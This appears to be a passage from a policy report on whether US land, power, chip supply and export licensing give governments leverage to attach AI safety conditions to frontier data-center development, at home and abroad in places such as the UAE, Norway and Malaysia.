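The Abilene campus is a better guide than Memphis to how long it takes to build from scratch. Crusoe, the developer, started construction in June 2024, and the first buildings were running about 15 months later, by September 2025. None of this required a federal landlord's consent.

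### State-owned and tribal land

Many western states own land that Congress gave them at statehood, mainly to raise money for schools. State managers hold it in trust and must earn a fair return. In Arizona, they must hold an auction to sell the land or lease it for more than ten years. A state could try to put AI security terms in a lease, but if the terms lowered the bids, the managers might have to justify them under their duty to the schools.

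Universities also control state land. Fermi America has a 99-year lease on more than 5,000 acres from the Texas Tech University System for Project Matador, the stalled Texas campus. The company announced the deal in June 2025 and planned up to 11 gigawatts of power. It needed the university's agreement and a state air permit. The site is next to Pantex, one of the two federal sites that RAND rated most highly, but good land and a good location for energy were not enough to attract a tenant.

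The largest campuses that xAI, OpenAI and Meta run today are on private land, so for now the tribal route can be judged mainly by its legal rules. The federal government holds most reservation land in trust, and a tribe that leases it to an outside company normally needs the Interior Department's approval, which can trigger federal environmental review. The HEARTH Act of 2012 lets a tribe sign business leases itself once the department has approved its leasing rules. These leases can run for 25 years, with two renewals of the same length.

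State and local zoning generally does not apply to tribal trust land, so a tribe could host a campus that the neighboring county would refuse, and set its own conditions. If a tribe approves its own leases, the federal government has little chance to add AI obligations unless the project needs another federal permit.

### Local bans and state tax breaks

More than 500 counties or municipalities restricted or banned data centers in 2026, according to The New Republic's *Trump Expands His Plan to Have Data Centers Take Over Public Lands*. The magazine also cites a count of at least 75 projects, worth $130 billion, that were interrupted in the first quarter of the year. The United States has more than 22,000 counties and municipalities, so only about 2 percent have restrictions, but the effect could be larger if these are concentrated where the power lines are best.

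A single county's ban gives the federal government little leverage, because the developer can go to the next county. Bans across a whole region would make federal land there more valuable, though some local rules would still matter. For example, Townsite planned to use air cooling on federal land to comply with the Southern Nevada Water Authority's ban on evaporative cooling.

Many states also offer data center owners a sales tax exemption on equipment if they invest enough and create enough jobs. In a state with a 6 percent sales tax, a company that bought $30 billion of chips and servers would save $1.8 billion, and it would save more each time it replaced the equipment. A state could make the exemption depend on security standards or model testing as well as jobs, and withdraw it from a company that broke the terms.

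But if another state offered the same exemption without security terms, and the developer could open there just as soon, the first state's inducement premium would be zero. To avoid this, states would have to act together or offer something the others lacked, such as spare power.

Building on federal land may weaken this lever. The AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* says that public land is exempt from state and local taxes and urges Congress to require payments in their place. But the law the Army uses for its leases expressly lets states and localities tax the tenant's interest in the property.

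### The federal share of planned capacity

Four federal projects have a published size in gigawatts: Portsmouth (10), Fort Bliss (3), Paducah (1.8) and Savannah River (1), for a total of 15.8. S&P forecasts that on-site plants will serve 22 to 32 gigawatts of North American data center demand by 2030, about a quarter of the new capacity. That implies 88 to 128 gigawatts of new capacity, which we can use as a rough national total.

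| Federal projects counted | Capacity | Share of 88–128 GW |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 15.8 GW | 12–18% |
| All except Portsmouth | 5.8 GW | 5–7% |

The share running by 2030 will almost certainly be lower than 12 percent. Portsmouth is a six-year construction project, according to Shillcock (2026), in *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site*, and Paducah will not be complete until 2031 at the earliest. Dugway, the newer Army sites and all Interior Department land would raise the share, but the count leaves them out because they have no published capacity. Even at 18 percent, more than four fifths of the new capacity would be elsewhere.

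### When land gives a government leverage

Suppose a developer can open a gigawatt campus on private land in 24 months, using its own engines. A federal agency needs nine months to choose a tenant, and the developer cannot order equipment until then. With time worth $200 million a month and all other costs equal, the premium depends on what the agency adds to the land:

| Federal offer | Opening month | Inducement premium |
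|---|---|---|
| Land only, with power 24 months after the award | 33 | −$1.8 billion |
| Land with power 12 months after the award | 21 | $0.6 billion |
| The same, with the tenant chosen in three months | 15 | $1.8 billion |

Only the last offer would cover the $1 billion of obligations in the earlier examples. To make it, the agency would have to finish most of the environmental review and secure the power before choosing a tenant. The developer would accept the obligations in return for electricity and a fast decision, and the agency could make much the same offer for a private site.

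Land by itself gives the government leverage when a developer can't find a substitute. This could happen if local bans spread across the regions with good power supply, if a customer wanted a campus inside a secure military base, or if a company wanted to expand a campus and the government owned the land next door.

Congress could set conditions for all federal land at once. The AI Now Institute bases its proposals on the Constitution's Property Clause, which gives Congress full authority over that land. A single set of terms would stop developers from looking for the most lenient agency, but those terms would not apply to private sites.

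By default, the military's leasing law limits leases to five years and lets the government revoke them at will, which would give it continuing leverage over a tenant. But few lenders would finance a multibillion-dollar campus on those terms, and the law lets officials grant longer leases and give up the right to revoke at will. After that, they can add an AI obligation only if the lease provides for it or the tenant wants something new. For a campus like Portsmouth, the best time to ask for one is before the developer signs the ground lease, when the government can still require the developer to bind whichever AI company moves in.

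## Chip supply outside government licensing

A developer with private land and its own generators still needs AI chips, which only a few companies design and manufacture.

### How an AI chip is made and sold

Most companies that sell AI chips don't manufacture them. Nvidia and AMD design theirs and pay contract manufacturers, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. Google designs the overall architecture of its AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), while its partner Broadcom does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

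A packaging firm or the manufacturer then joins the processor to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data quickly enough to keep it busy. Nvidia gets most of this memory from the South Korean company SK Hynix. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* reports that Samsung has agreed to work with AMD on the next generation.

The United States can regulate chips made in Taiwan or South Korea because the factories rely on American technology. Its foreign direct product rules can cover a foreign-made product that contains no American parts. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains that the product must come directly from US technology or software, or from a plant whose essential equipment is American. An AI chip covered by these rules stays covered after someone builds it into a server abroad.

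Officials can use this power quickly. In autumn 2024, TSMC told the Commerce Department that one of its chips was in an AI processor sold by Huawei, a Chinese company under US trade restrictions. Within weeks, the department sent TSMC a letter restricting shipments of advanced AI chips to China, and TSMC told affected customers it was suspending deliveries, according to Reuters' *U.S. Ordered TSMC to Halt Shipments to China* (2024). Such a letter binds only the company that receives it, but it takes effect without the months of work a new rule requires.

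### Buying chips for use in the United States

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) notes that the law behind US chip export controls authorizes the government to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export leaves the United States, a reexport goes from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes who uses an item or what it is used for within a foreign country. A company that buys Nvidia chips from a US seller for its data center in Texas does none of these, so there is no export license to which officials could attach a safety condition.

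Export rules can even help a US developer that refuses every safety obligation, by protecting its chip supply. Under the January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China, a seller must certify that the sales won't divert factory capacity from chips for US users. The number of these H200s it ships to China and Macau also can't exceed half the number it ships to US customers, according to the Federal Register text.

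Congress could require a license for large domestic chip purchases. But that would be a legal duty rather than an inducement, and a Congress willing to pass it could impose the safety obligations directly. The main reason to license chip purchases instead would be easier enforcement, because a few companies sell nearly all the chips.

Officials could try to use the Defense Production Act as an inducement by moving coalition members to the front of Nvidia's queue, as the Institute for Progress proposed for turbines. Nvidia is a US company, but the Act doesn't bind TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so a priority order could change who gets the chips without increasing the number made.

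Suppliers could also set conditions themselves. NDTV Profit reports that Nvidia has said it will not sell to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, so a chip designer can restrict its customers when it has a reason to. A designer has less reason to ask US developers for safety commitments, because a developer that refused could buy from a rival. Suppliers could prevent this by all agreeing on the same terms, but they might then face antitrust claims.

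### How much the other chip designers can supply

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures computing power in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit calculations by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. This measure is rough because real performance also depends on factors such as memory and networking. Most of Epoch's estimates could also be off by about half in either direction.

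In January 2026, the world's stock of AI chips exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents and needed more than 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A data center draws about twice as much power as its chips alone, so a 1-gigawatt campus would hold about 750,000 H100-equivalents with that mix of chips, and more with only the newest chips.

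The table uses that figure to estimate how long each designer would take to fill one campus with its entire output. The shipment figures come from Voronoi's *Ranked*, the 2026 shares from Hindustan Times, and the planned capacity from Exame's *Chips de IA* (2026).

| Chips | Shipped in the last quarter of 2025, in H100-equivalents | Time to fill a 1 GW campus at that rate | Share of computing power shipped, April–June 2026 | Announced deals with leading AI developers, for 2026 or later |
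|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.96 million | 3 weeks | 62.5% | 12.11 GW |
| Google TPU | 976,000 | 2 months | 25.4% | 6 GW |
| AMD | 226,000 | 10 months | 4.1% | 8 GW |
| Amazon Trainium | 221,000 | 10 months | 4.6% | 7 GW |
| Huawei Ascend | 132,000 | 17 months | 3.2% | None listed |
| Custom chips made with Broadcom | Not counted | Not known | Not counted | 10 GW |
| Cerebras | Not counted | Not known | Not counted | 0.75 GW |

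The last column comes from a November 2026 report by Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge* reported his original finding that Nvidia's share of future computing agreements with leading developers had fallen from more than 80 percent to 39 percent. Exame reported that he revised the 39 percent figure to 28 percent.

The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that Nvidia has lost that much of the market. The earlier 83 percent is Nvidia's share of AI chip revenue from 2023 to 2025, while the 28 percent is its share of the electrical capacity in announced deals, some of which may shrink or never happen. Nvidia's share of the computing power shipped has been at least 58 percent in every quarter since the start of 2025. Bloomberg Intelligence put its share of the accelerator market at 86 percent in both 2024 and 2025, according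 to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia faces its biggest threat yet* (2026).

Google is the largest alternative by far. One of its current Ironwood TPUs has about as much computing power as 2.3 H100s, so a linked group of 9,216 provides about 21,000 H100-equivalents. Google DeepMind trains its models on TPUs, so a developer does not need Nvidia chips to train frontier models. Google used to mainly rent TPUs to other companies, but in April 2026 its parent company, Alphabet, said it would supply them to selected customers for their own data centers.

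Anthropic has gone furthest in using several suppliers. It trains and runs its Claude models on Google, Amazon and Nvidia chips, and in April 2026 it said it was using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. It has also arranged to use up to 2 gigawatts of AMD chips, with the first gigawatt due in the first half of 2027. OpenAI has a 6-gigawatt agreement with AMD, whose first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026. In October 2025, OpenAI also announced a 10-gigawatt deal with Broadcom for chips of its own design.

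These agreements also show that the smaller suppliers have little spare capacity. At its late-2025 rate, AMD would need more than six years to deliver the 8 gigawatts it has already promised. Its data center revenue grew 97 percent in a year, but a developer that turned to AMD after refusing Nvidia's terms would still have to wait behind customers that signed earlier.

### What it costs to change designer

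Developers write much of their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. AMD says its tools are not directly interchangeable with Nvidia's, although it offers a program that translates some CUDA code. Amazon claims widely used tools such as PyTorch run on its Trainium chips without changes.

AI models may be making the move easier. Cembalest reports that an unnamed leading developer used to need six to twelve months to adapt and deploy models on AMD chips, and now needs three days because its own AI model helps with the engineering. At the earlier illustrative value of $200 million a month, the delay would cost about $20 million instead of $1.2 to $2.4 billion. This is a single account with few details, and Anna Wu of Floodlines Research still calls the move slow and costly.

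Rival chips also perform well in some tests. Cembalest cites an Epoch model in which AMD's MI455X ranks ahead of the other chips compared for inference (running a finished AI model to answer requests). In a SemiAnalysis test with the Chinese model Qwen 3.5, TPUs produced more output per dollar than Nvidia's chips at most speeds. Both comparisons concern inference, so they are weaker evidence about training a frontier model.

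If these results hold more widely, a safety condition imposed only by Nvidia would give a developer little reason to join a coalition, unless the other suppliers had sold out. The premium would then depend on how much longer the developer had to wait for AMD or Google chips than for Nvidia's. A developer that ordered early enough might lose no time, because the chips could arrive before the building was ready.

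### The rules for chip designers

A developer that switches from Nvidia to a rival chip designer usually still depends on TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia and its rivals. A condition on Nvidia's sales would have covered 62.5 percent of the computing power shipped between April and June 2026. A condition on TSMC's output could have covered up to 97 percent, if TSMC made all the chips sold by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD.

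US rules already make TSMC check whose designs it is manufacturing. Since January 2025, a manufacturer has had to presume that most processors made with a "16/14 nanometer" process or a newer one are AI chips subject to export controls. Smaller numbers mean newer processes, and leading AI chips use 7 nanometers or below. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* lists three ways to overcome that presumption:

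- The designer has "approved" or "authorized" status.
- The manufacturer packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and attests to what the chip can do.
- A packaging company on a US government list packages the chip.

The November 2026 rule removed the two packaging routes for designers that are in China or certain other countries, or that have a parent company there. It also added a licensing requirement that applies whatever the destination. A manufacturer or packaging company now needs a license to transfer certain AI chips if their designer is neither approved nor authorized, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. (The same rule requires licenses for shipments to several more countries.)

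Approved designers are companies that US officials have reviewed and put on a list. The list includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and the Taiwanese companies MediaTek and Realtek, but no company from mainland China, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*. Authorized status is a temporary alternative for designers based in Taiwan or certain favored countries. Israel is not one of those countries, so Israeli companies need approval. An April 2026 rule gave designers until December 31, 2026 to apply for approval, after which an applicant can count as authorized for 180 days.

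The new requirements immediately led TSMC to halt affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customer obtains a US license. TSMC generally limits those customers to the much older 28- and 40-nanometer processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) relays a report that TSMC also held some shipments for designers outside China while it checked their compliance. Samsung also suspended some deliveries to Chinese customers, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*.

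A US developer that designs its own chips may therefore need approved status, or a partner that has it. In theory, officials could ask for security commitments in return. But the categories exist to keep advanced chips away from China, and a safety condition would probably face a legal challenge. The license requirement also might not apply to a shipment from Taiwan to a data center in Texas. Law firms describe the requirement as worldwide, but the law behind it covers exports, reexports and transfers, not deliveries into the United States. Even if it did apply, a developer refused approval could buy Nvidia chips instead.

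### Chinese chips

Chinese chips are a poor alternative for a US developer. Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier in Epoch's data, shipped only 3.2 percent of the computing power between April and June 2026, and Chinese AI companies want those chips too. Chinese manufacturers such as SMIC are short of capacity, and US rules have restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024.

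Huawei's Ascend chips are the one case in which export rules clearly affect the use of a chip inside the United States. Guidance from May 2025 warns that using them "risks violating" the rules, Mondaq reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security believes the manufacturers probably used US technology without the required license, and a general prohibition bars anyone from knowingly buying, using, financing or servicing a product involved in an export violation. A US company that wanted to run Ascend chips would have to confirm that the supplier had the required authorizations, or get a waiver if it did not. The guidance makes an exception for testing a chip to find out what it can do.

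The US government has more legal control over US developers' use of Huawei chips than over their use of Nvidia chips. This gives it little leverage, because few US developers would want Huawei chips when they can freely buy better ones.

### Chips that developers already own

If a government cut off future supply, developers would still have the chips they already own. Epoch AI thinks a typical AI chip probably lasts three to six years, but the exact figure is disputed. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Developers that rent most of their chips would have much less to fall back on.

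Old chips lose their competitive value well before they wear out. The main designers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, the world's stock would double from 15 million to 30 million in about ten months. If a developer bought nothing during that time, its share of the world's computing power would fall by half, even if none of its chips failed. It could still train models as large as its current ones, and better training methods might make them more capable. A cutoff would therefore slow the developer, but it would not remove the risks of models it can already build.

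### Illegal diversion

The figures for illegal diversion are poorly supported. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* reports that an executive is suspected of helping to divert $7.5 billion in Nvidia chips, and cites unnamed sources for a total of 1.5 million chips. No known court ruling or official penalty has confirmed either number.

The two figures are hard to reconcile. At Epoch's estimated prices of roughly $25,000 to $42,000 a chip, $7.5 billion would buy between 180,000 and 300,000 chips. The other, larger figure would equal about a fifth of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia said it had shipped outside China by October 2025. That figure may cover many more cases, or it may be wrong.

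Diversion matters mainly for Chinese companies that cannot get licenses, since a US developer can buy the same chips legally.

### Which developers could do without licensed chips

Under current law, any US developer with enough money can reach frontier scale in the United States without using chips that require a government license. The inducement premium from chip licensing is therefore zero for a domestic campus. This is true even when chips are scarce, because coalition members and holdouts wait in the same queue for them.

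A safety condition imposed by Nvidia alone would affect some developers much more than others. Google could keep using its TPUs, which gave it more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic could probably stay at the frontier too, but it would depend more on Google and Amazon, which could set their own terms. OpenAI would need AMD and Broadcom to deliver on time. xAI, which built its Memphis data centers around Nvidia chips, would probably lose the most time.

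If TSMC or every US chip designer imposed the condition, no US developer could build a new frontier-scale campus without accepting it. Huawei could not replace those suppliers, and a developer's existing chips would keep it competitive for only a year or two. But a condition that broad would need a new law, or an agreement among suppliers that compete for the same customers.

US licensing already covers most of the advanced chips that Chinese developers want to import, so they have to rely on Huawei and other domestic suppliers, the chips they already have, and computing power rented abroad.

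## Building data centers in other countries

Any developer can try building or leasing data centers outside its home country. The host country supplies the land, electricity and permits. But the chips still come from designers whose products fall under US export rules, so a US developer that needs no license for chips in Texas may need one for the same chips in Saudi Arabia.

A foreign project often starts with a local partner that controls the site. The Emirati company G42 is building the Stargate UAE campus in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, according to Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE*. The partner gets the host government's approval to build and arranges the power. Before shipping the chips, a supplier has to check the US rules for the destination, for the companies that will receive and use the chips, and for the home country of each company's ultimate parent. The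 developer can then install the machines and send over a copy of its model.

### Where US chips need a license

The current rules took effect on November 19, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security published the interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. (An interim final rule applies while the agency is still collecting comments.) The new rule replaced the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement with one that covers only certain destinations and users.

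Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries where shipments of advanced chips now need a license. About 40 of them were on the list before November. The rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of what the bureau calls "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that buyers there might pass chips on to Chinese companies or other barred users.

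The requirements depend on the developer's home country as well as the site:

| Location of the site | US developer | Developer from an allied country | Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway and most of Europe | No license | No license | License, normally refused |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | No license if the supplier reports monthly | License, decided case by case | License, normally refused |
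| United Arab Emirates | No license for approved companies, otherwise a license that officials normally grant | Same as for a US developer | License, normally refused |
| Saudi Arabia | License, normally granted | License, normally granted | License, normally refused |

"Normally granted" and "normally refused" refer to the presumptions of approval and denial that A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes. Officials can depart from either presumption.

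US developers have a large advantage in the five newly listed countries. Shipments are exempt if the recipient or end user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. In return, the supplier must report each transaction to the bureau by the first business day of the following month. Each report lists the parties, their ultimate parents, any additional end users, and the destination, product, quantity and computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The US government will therefore learn more from its export rules about a US company's chips in Malaysia than about the same company's chips in Texas, although the reports don't cover the models that the company trains.

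The exemption also lets a US developer build in Malaysia without a license, even though the bureau considers the country a diversion risk. The developer would still need a license in Saudi Arabia, where a requirement introduced in 2023 applies regardless of the customer.

Developers from allied countries have no such exemption. A French company can put US chips in France or Norway without a license, but it needs one to put them in Malaysia, even if a US competitor there does not. Officials then consider how effective Malaysia's own export controls are and how well it cooperates with the bureau on enforcement.

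Building abroad gives a Chinese developer land and power but doesn't solve its chip problem, because US export restrictions apply to Chinese companies wherever they build. If a Chinese company builds a data center in Norway, its supplier still needs a license to send it advanced US chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security reviews license applications for some lower-performance chips case by case and normally refuses the rest. The company could use Huawei chips instead, but these are scarce.

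### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has its own arrangement, which took effect on July 10, 2026. It keeps the license requirement for AI chips but exempts approved recipients. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) describes who qualifies:

- UAE government agencies, though not state-owned companies or contractors.
- Two Emirati AI companies. They must become US companies by April 6, 2027, or apply to keep their approval.
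- Certain US AI companies and their subsidiaries in the UAE.

The company that receives the chips and every company that uses them must be approved. If an approved recipient rents to an unapproved user, the shipment needs a license. The November rule kept these requirements.

Companies can apply to the bureau to join the list. Officials judge applicants case by case on US national security and foreign policy interests, including their ability to comply and their track record. These criteria do not mention model evaluations or the protection of model weights, but they are broad enough that officials could probably ask about security. Of the chip rules now in force, the UAE list comes closest to a conditional input that could affect a US AI developer. The government chooses each recipient by name, and a developer it leaves out has to apply for a license instead.

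That gives the government limited leverage, because officials normally grant those licenses anyway. A refusal would also affect only the developer's UAE plans.

Khazna Data Centers, a G42 company, is developing Stargate UAE, which is to have 1 gigawatt of capacity within a 5-gigawatt campus. The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) reported in October 2025 that G42 expected to complete the full gigawatt in three years. In December 2025, the head of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund said the first 200 megawatts would be ready in the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, 2025).

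Epoch AI projected a later date for the first phase, December 2026, and noted that a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, was running more than a year late. It expected the full gigawatt to be completed in January 2028 at a total cost of $37.9 billion, including $7.6 billion for the first 200 megawatts. No opening has been confirmed.

Workers began clearing land for the UAE campus in June 2025. Epoch AI's dates imply that it would have 200 megawatts after about 18 months and a gigawatt after about 31. A hypothetical private US campus that uses its own engines might instead open at full size in month 24. At the earlier illustrative value of $200 million a month for each gigawatt, the UAE campus would produce $240 million in the six months before the US campus opens. Over the next seven months, it would produce $1.12 billion less than the US campus, because it would have only a fifth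 of the capacity. If all other costs were equal, a developer that built the UAE campus instead of the US one would be $880 million worse off. A developer that wanted both could still gain from building the UAE campus.

### Saudi Arabia and Norway

Chip licenses can limit a foreign data center long before land or power does. In November 2025, xAI and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced plans for a 500-megawatt data center in the kingdom. The same month, the US Commerce Department authorized Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, those chips would use roughly 70 megawatts, or about a seventh of the data center's planned capacity. Even if all of them had gone to the xAI project, it would have needed further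 approvals to reach its planned size.

Norway offers hydropower without a US license requirement. In July 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate Norway, a planned 230-megawatt data center near the northern town of Narvik that the partners hoped to expand by another 290 megawatts. Nscale, a British data center company, and the Norwegian industrial group Aker were to own it jointly, and they aimed to install 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. The partners also promised priority access for Norwegian startups and researchers, a benefit to the host country unrelated to how a developer protects or tests its models.

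Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) confirms that European data centers can keep buying US chips for ordinary customers after November, but they need a license if they provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A US developer serving its own customers therefore doesn't need a US official to approve its chips in Norway, which makes Norway a better test than the Gulf of building abroad as an outside option.

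### Johor and Malaysia's terms

The Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait from Singapore, has attracted data centers with cheap land and labor. InfoCom's *Οι τεχνολογικοί κολοσσοί θα πληρώνουν περισσότερο για ενέργεια στη Μαλαισία* (2025) counted 22 in operation there, eight under construction and more than 30 planned. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Chinese company ByteDance had announced large projects in Malaysia, most of them in Johor. Johor aimed to reach 2.7 gigawatts of capacity by 2027. The Malaysian government had approved 117 projects nationwide by November 2026, and 55 were operating.

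Malaysia has become more selective about data centers as its power and water come under strain. Its environment minister said that officials now favored projects involving advanced technology and that companies should expect to pay more for power and water. He said many were already willing to. The country also had its first protest against an AI data center, according to *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners*.

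Malaysia's government is now planning a law that would require data centers to report their electricity use, the number of AI chips they import, their locations, their operators and the large cloud companies behind them, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said (The Vanguard USA, *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure*, 2026). Data centers will also pay for all the power they reserve, so one that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 50 will be billed for all 100.

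The chip disclosure would cover only chips under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). A data center filled with Huawei chips could therefore leave them undisclosed. The government expects to put its data center bill before Parliament in 2027.

Malaysia says it wants to keep US-controlled chips in the country and make better use of its power supply. Neither aim has much to do with AI safety, but a government that wanted to inspect large training runs would also need a record of who operates each site and with how many chips.

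Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out that power use does not reveal how many chips a site contains. Nvidia rates its H100 at 700 watts and its B200 at 1,000, so 7 megawatts could supply 10,000 H100s or 7,000 B200s. The B200s would have about 60 percent more computing power by the US measure of total processing performance. Officials would have to inspect the machines to tell which chips a site uses, and Johari did not say whether they would.

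Malaysia also lacks basic information about chip imports. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari told Parliament on December 1, 2026, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He asked Washington for a list of buyers. The difficulty arises partly because many data center operators rent space and power to tenants that bring their own machines. These operators may not know who ultimately uses the chips, and confidentiality agreements limit what they can disclose.

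### Would developers move to escape safety conditions?

Moving data centers abroad helps a developer avoid only some obligations. A developer can already avoid the terms of a federal land lease by building on private land at home. Training models in Norway doesn't exempt a company from a US law that applies to it wherever it trains. A law can also apply to everyone who sells in a market. The European Union's AI Act, for example, covers providers that sell general-purpose AI models in the EU, even if they trained the models elsewhere.

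Building data centers abroad is most useful to AI developers for avoiding rules on domestic data centers, such as a hypothetical US law requiring security inspections at every large training site in the country. Congress could reduce that advantage by applying the same requirements to US companies' foreign sites.

A developer could also move its headquarters, but under the present export rules that would make it harder to get chips. A US company that moved its headquarters to Singapore and had no US parent would lose its exemption in the five newly listed countries. The current rules instead give some foreign companies a reason to become American, since the two Emirati AI companies must do so to keep their approval without reapplying.

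There is some evidence that regulation has moved data centers. Singapore allowed no new ones from 2019 to 2022 because of concerns about their energy use, and InfoCom reports that this contributed to Johor's growth. Johor's cheap land and labor also helped, so it's hard to say how many projects moved because of the ban.

US export controls had a similar effect on capacity for Chinese companies. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips after the US tightened restrictions on China. Chinese companies could not buy the best chips but apparently could legally rent them in neighboring countries. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the analyst Dylan Patel said Malaysia had been adding about 3 gigawatts over a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Johor's target of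 2.7 gigawatts by 2027 suggests his figure included capacity still under construction.

Singapore closed its market to new data centers, and the United States withheld chips from Chinese buyers. Both governments refused companies something they needed, so neither case shows how a developer would respond to an offer of plentiful power or chips in return for protecting its models. No US developer is known to have moved a site abroad because of an AI safety rule, but there have been few such rules.

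### What a developer gives up by going abroad

A foreign host that can connect spare power quickly has much more to offer than one that only has low electricity prices. If a foreign site drawing a steady gigawatt paid half the average US industrial price of $86 a megawatt-hour, it would save about $377 million a year. Opening two months earlier would be worth more than that, at $200 million a month.

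The main security concern is that a site running a model needs a copy of its weights. Local contractors and staff may have physical access to the machines, and the host government could try to obtain the weights through its courts or security services. A developer can encrypt the weights and restrict who enters the building, but it has less control than it would over a site in its own country. The developer might train its most valuable models at home and send only finished ones abroad, but then the foreign site would not replace a domestic training campus.

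The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted exports of the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. The November rule removed that restriction, so US officials can no longer use it to set security conditions when a developer sends such a model to a foreign data center.

Distance matters more for some uses of a foreign data center than for others. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a message from Texas to Abu Dhabi and back takes at least 130 milliseconds. A customer waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer might not notice that delay. It would slow training far too much if chips in the two places had to exchange data constantly, so a developer would normally keep such work within one campus or region. But if the whole training run takes place in Abu Dhabi, the distance from Texas hardly affects it. At 10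 gigabits a second, the developer could send a finished one-terabyte model home in about 13 minutes. A rule that applied only to domestic training sites would not cover that model, even if the developer used it in the United States.

Foreign sites are exposed to changes in US policy as well as the host country's. The Trump administration imposed a license requirement on Malaysia eighteen months after it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, and the Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. A planned campus will need new chips every few years, and its developer has no guarantee that the same rules will apply to the next purchase.

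Data centers in the Gulf also face military risks. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited the UAE's role in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, when explaining the country's favorable treatment. The alliance improves the UAE's access to chips, but a conflict could make its data centers targets or interrupt their supplies.

### Competition and agreement among host countries

Host countries that compete for the same campus have a reason to drop costly conditions. Suppose country A can open a campus in 18 months and country B in 24, all other costs are equal, and each month of delay costs the developer $200 million. If B imposes no obligations, A can impose obligations costing up to $1.2 billion, the cost of waiting six more months for B. If B found enough power to open in 18 months too, the developer would choose whichever country asked for less, and neither could impose anything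 unless the other did the same.

If countries A and B agreed to impose the same obligations, A could demand more from the developer. The developer's best alternative would then be C, where the campus would open 12 months later than in A. A and B could impose up to $2.4 billion of obligations before A lost the campus to C.

But B would have a reason to break that agreement. Suppose both countries impose requirements that would cost the developer $1.5 billion. The developer chooses A because the data center would open sooner there, and B gets nothing. If B drops its requirements, the developer moves to B, where the delay would cost only $1.2 billion. If A's requirements cost $1 billion instead, the developer would stay in A even if B asked for nothing. So without a way to punish B, an agreement achieves little more than A could get alone.

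Host countries don't always undercut each other. Electricity is scarce enough that Malaysia has been able to raise its charges and still attract projects. It has also used its bargaining power to protect its electricity and water supplies.

The United States can use its control over chips to enforce a common standard. Officials already consider a host country's export controls when they decide licenses for the five newly listed countries. The Commerce Department will also monitor countries for signs that they tolerate evasion, and it could respond by restricting imports or putting companies on a trade blacklist, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

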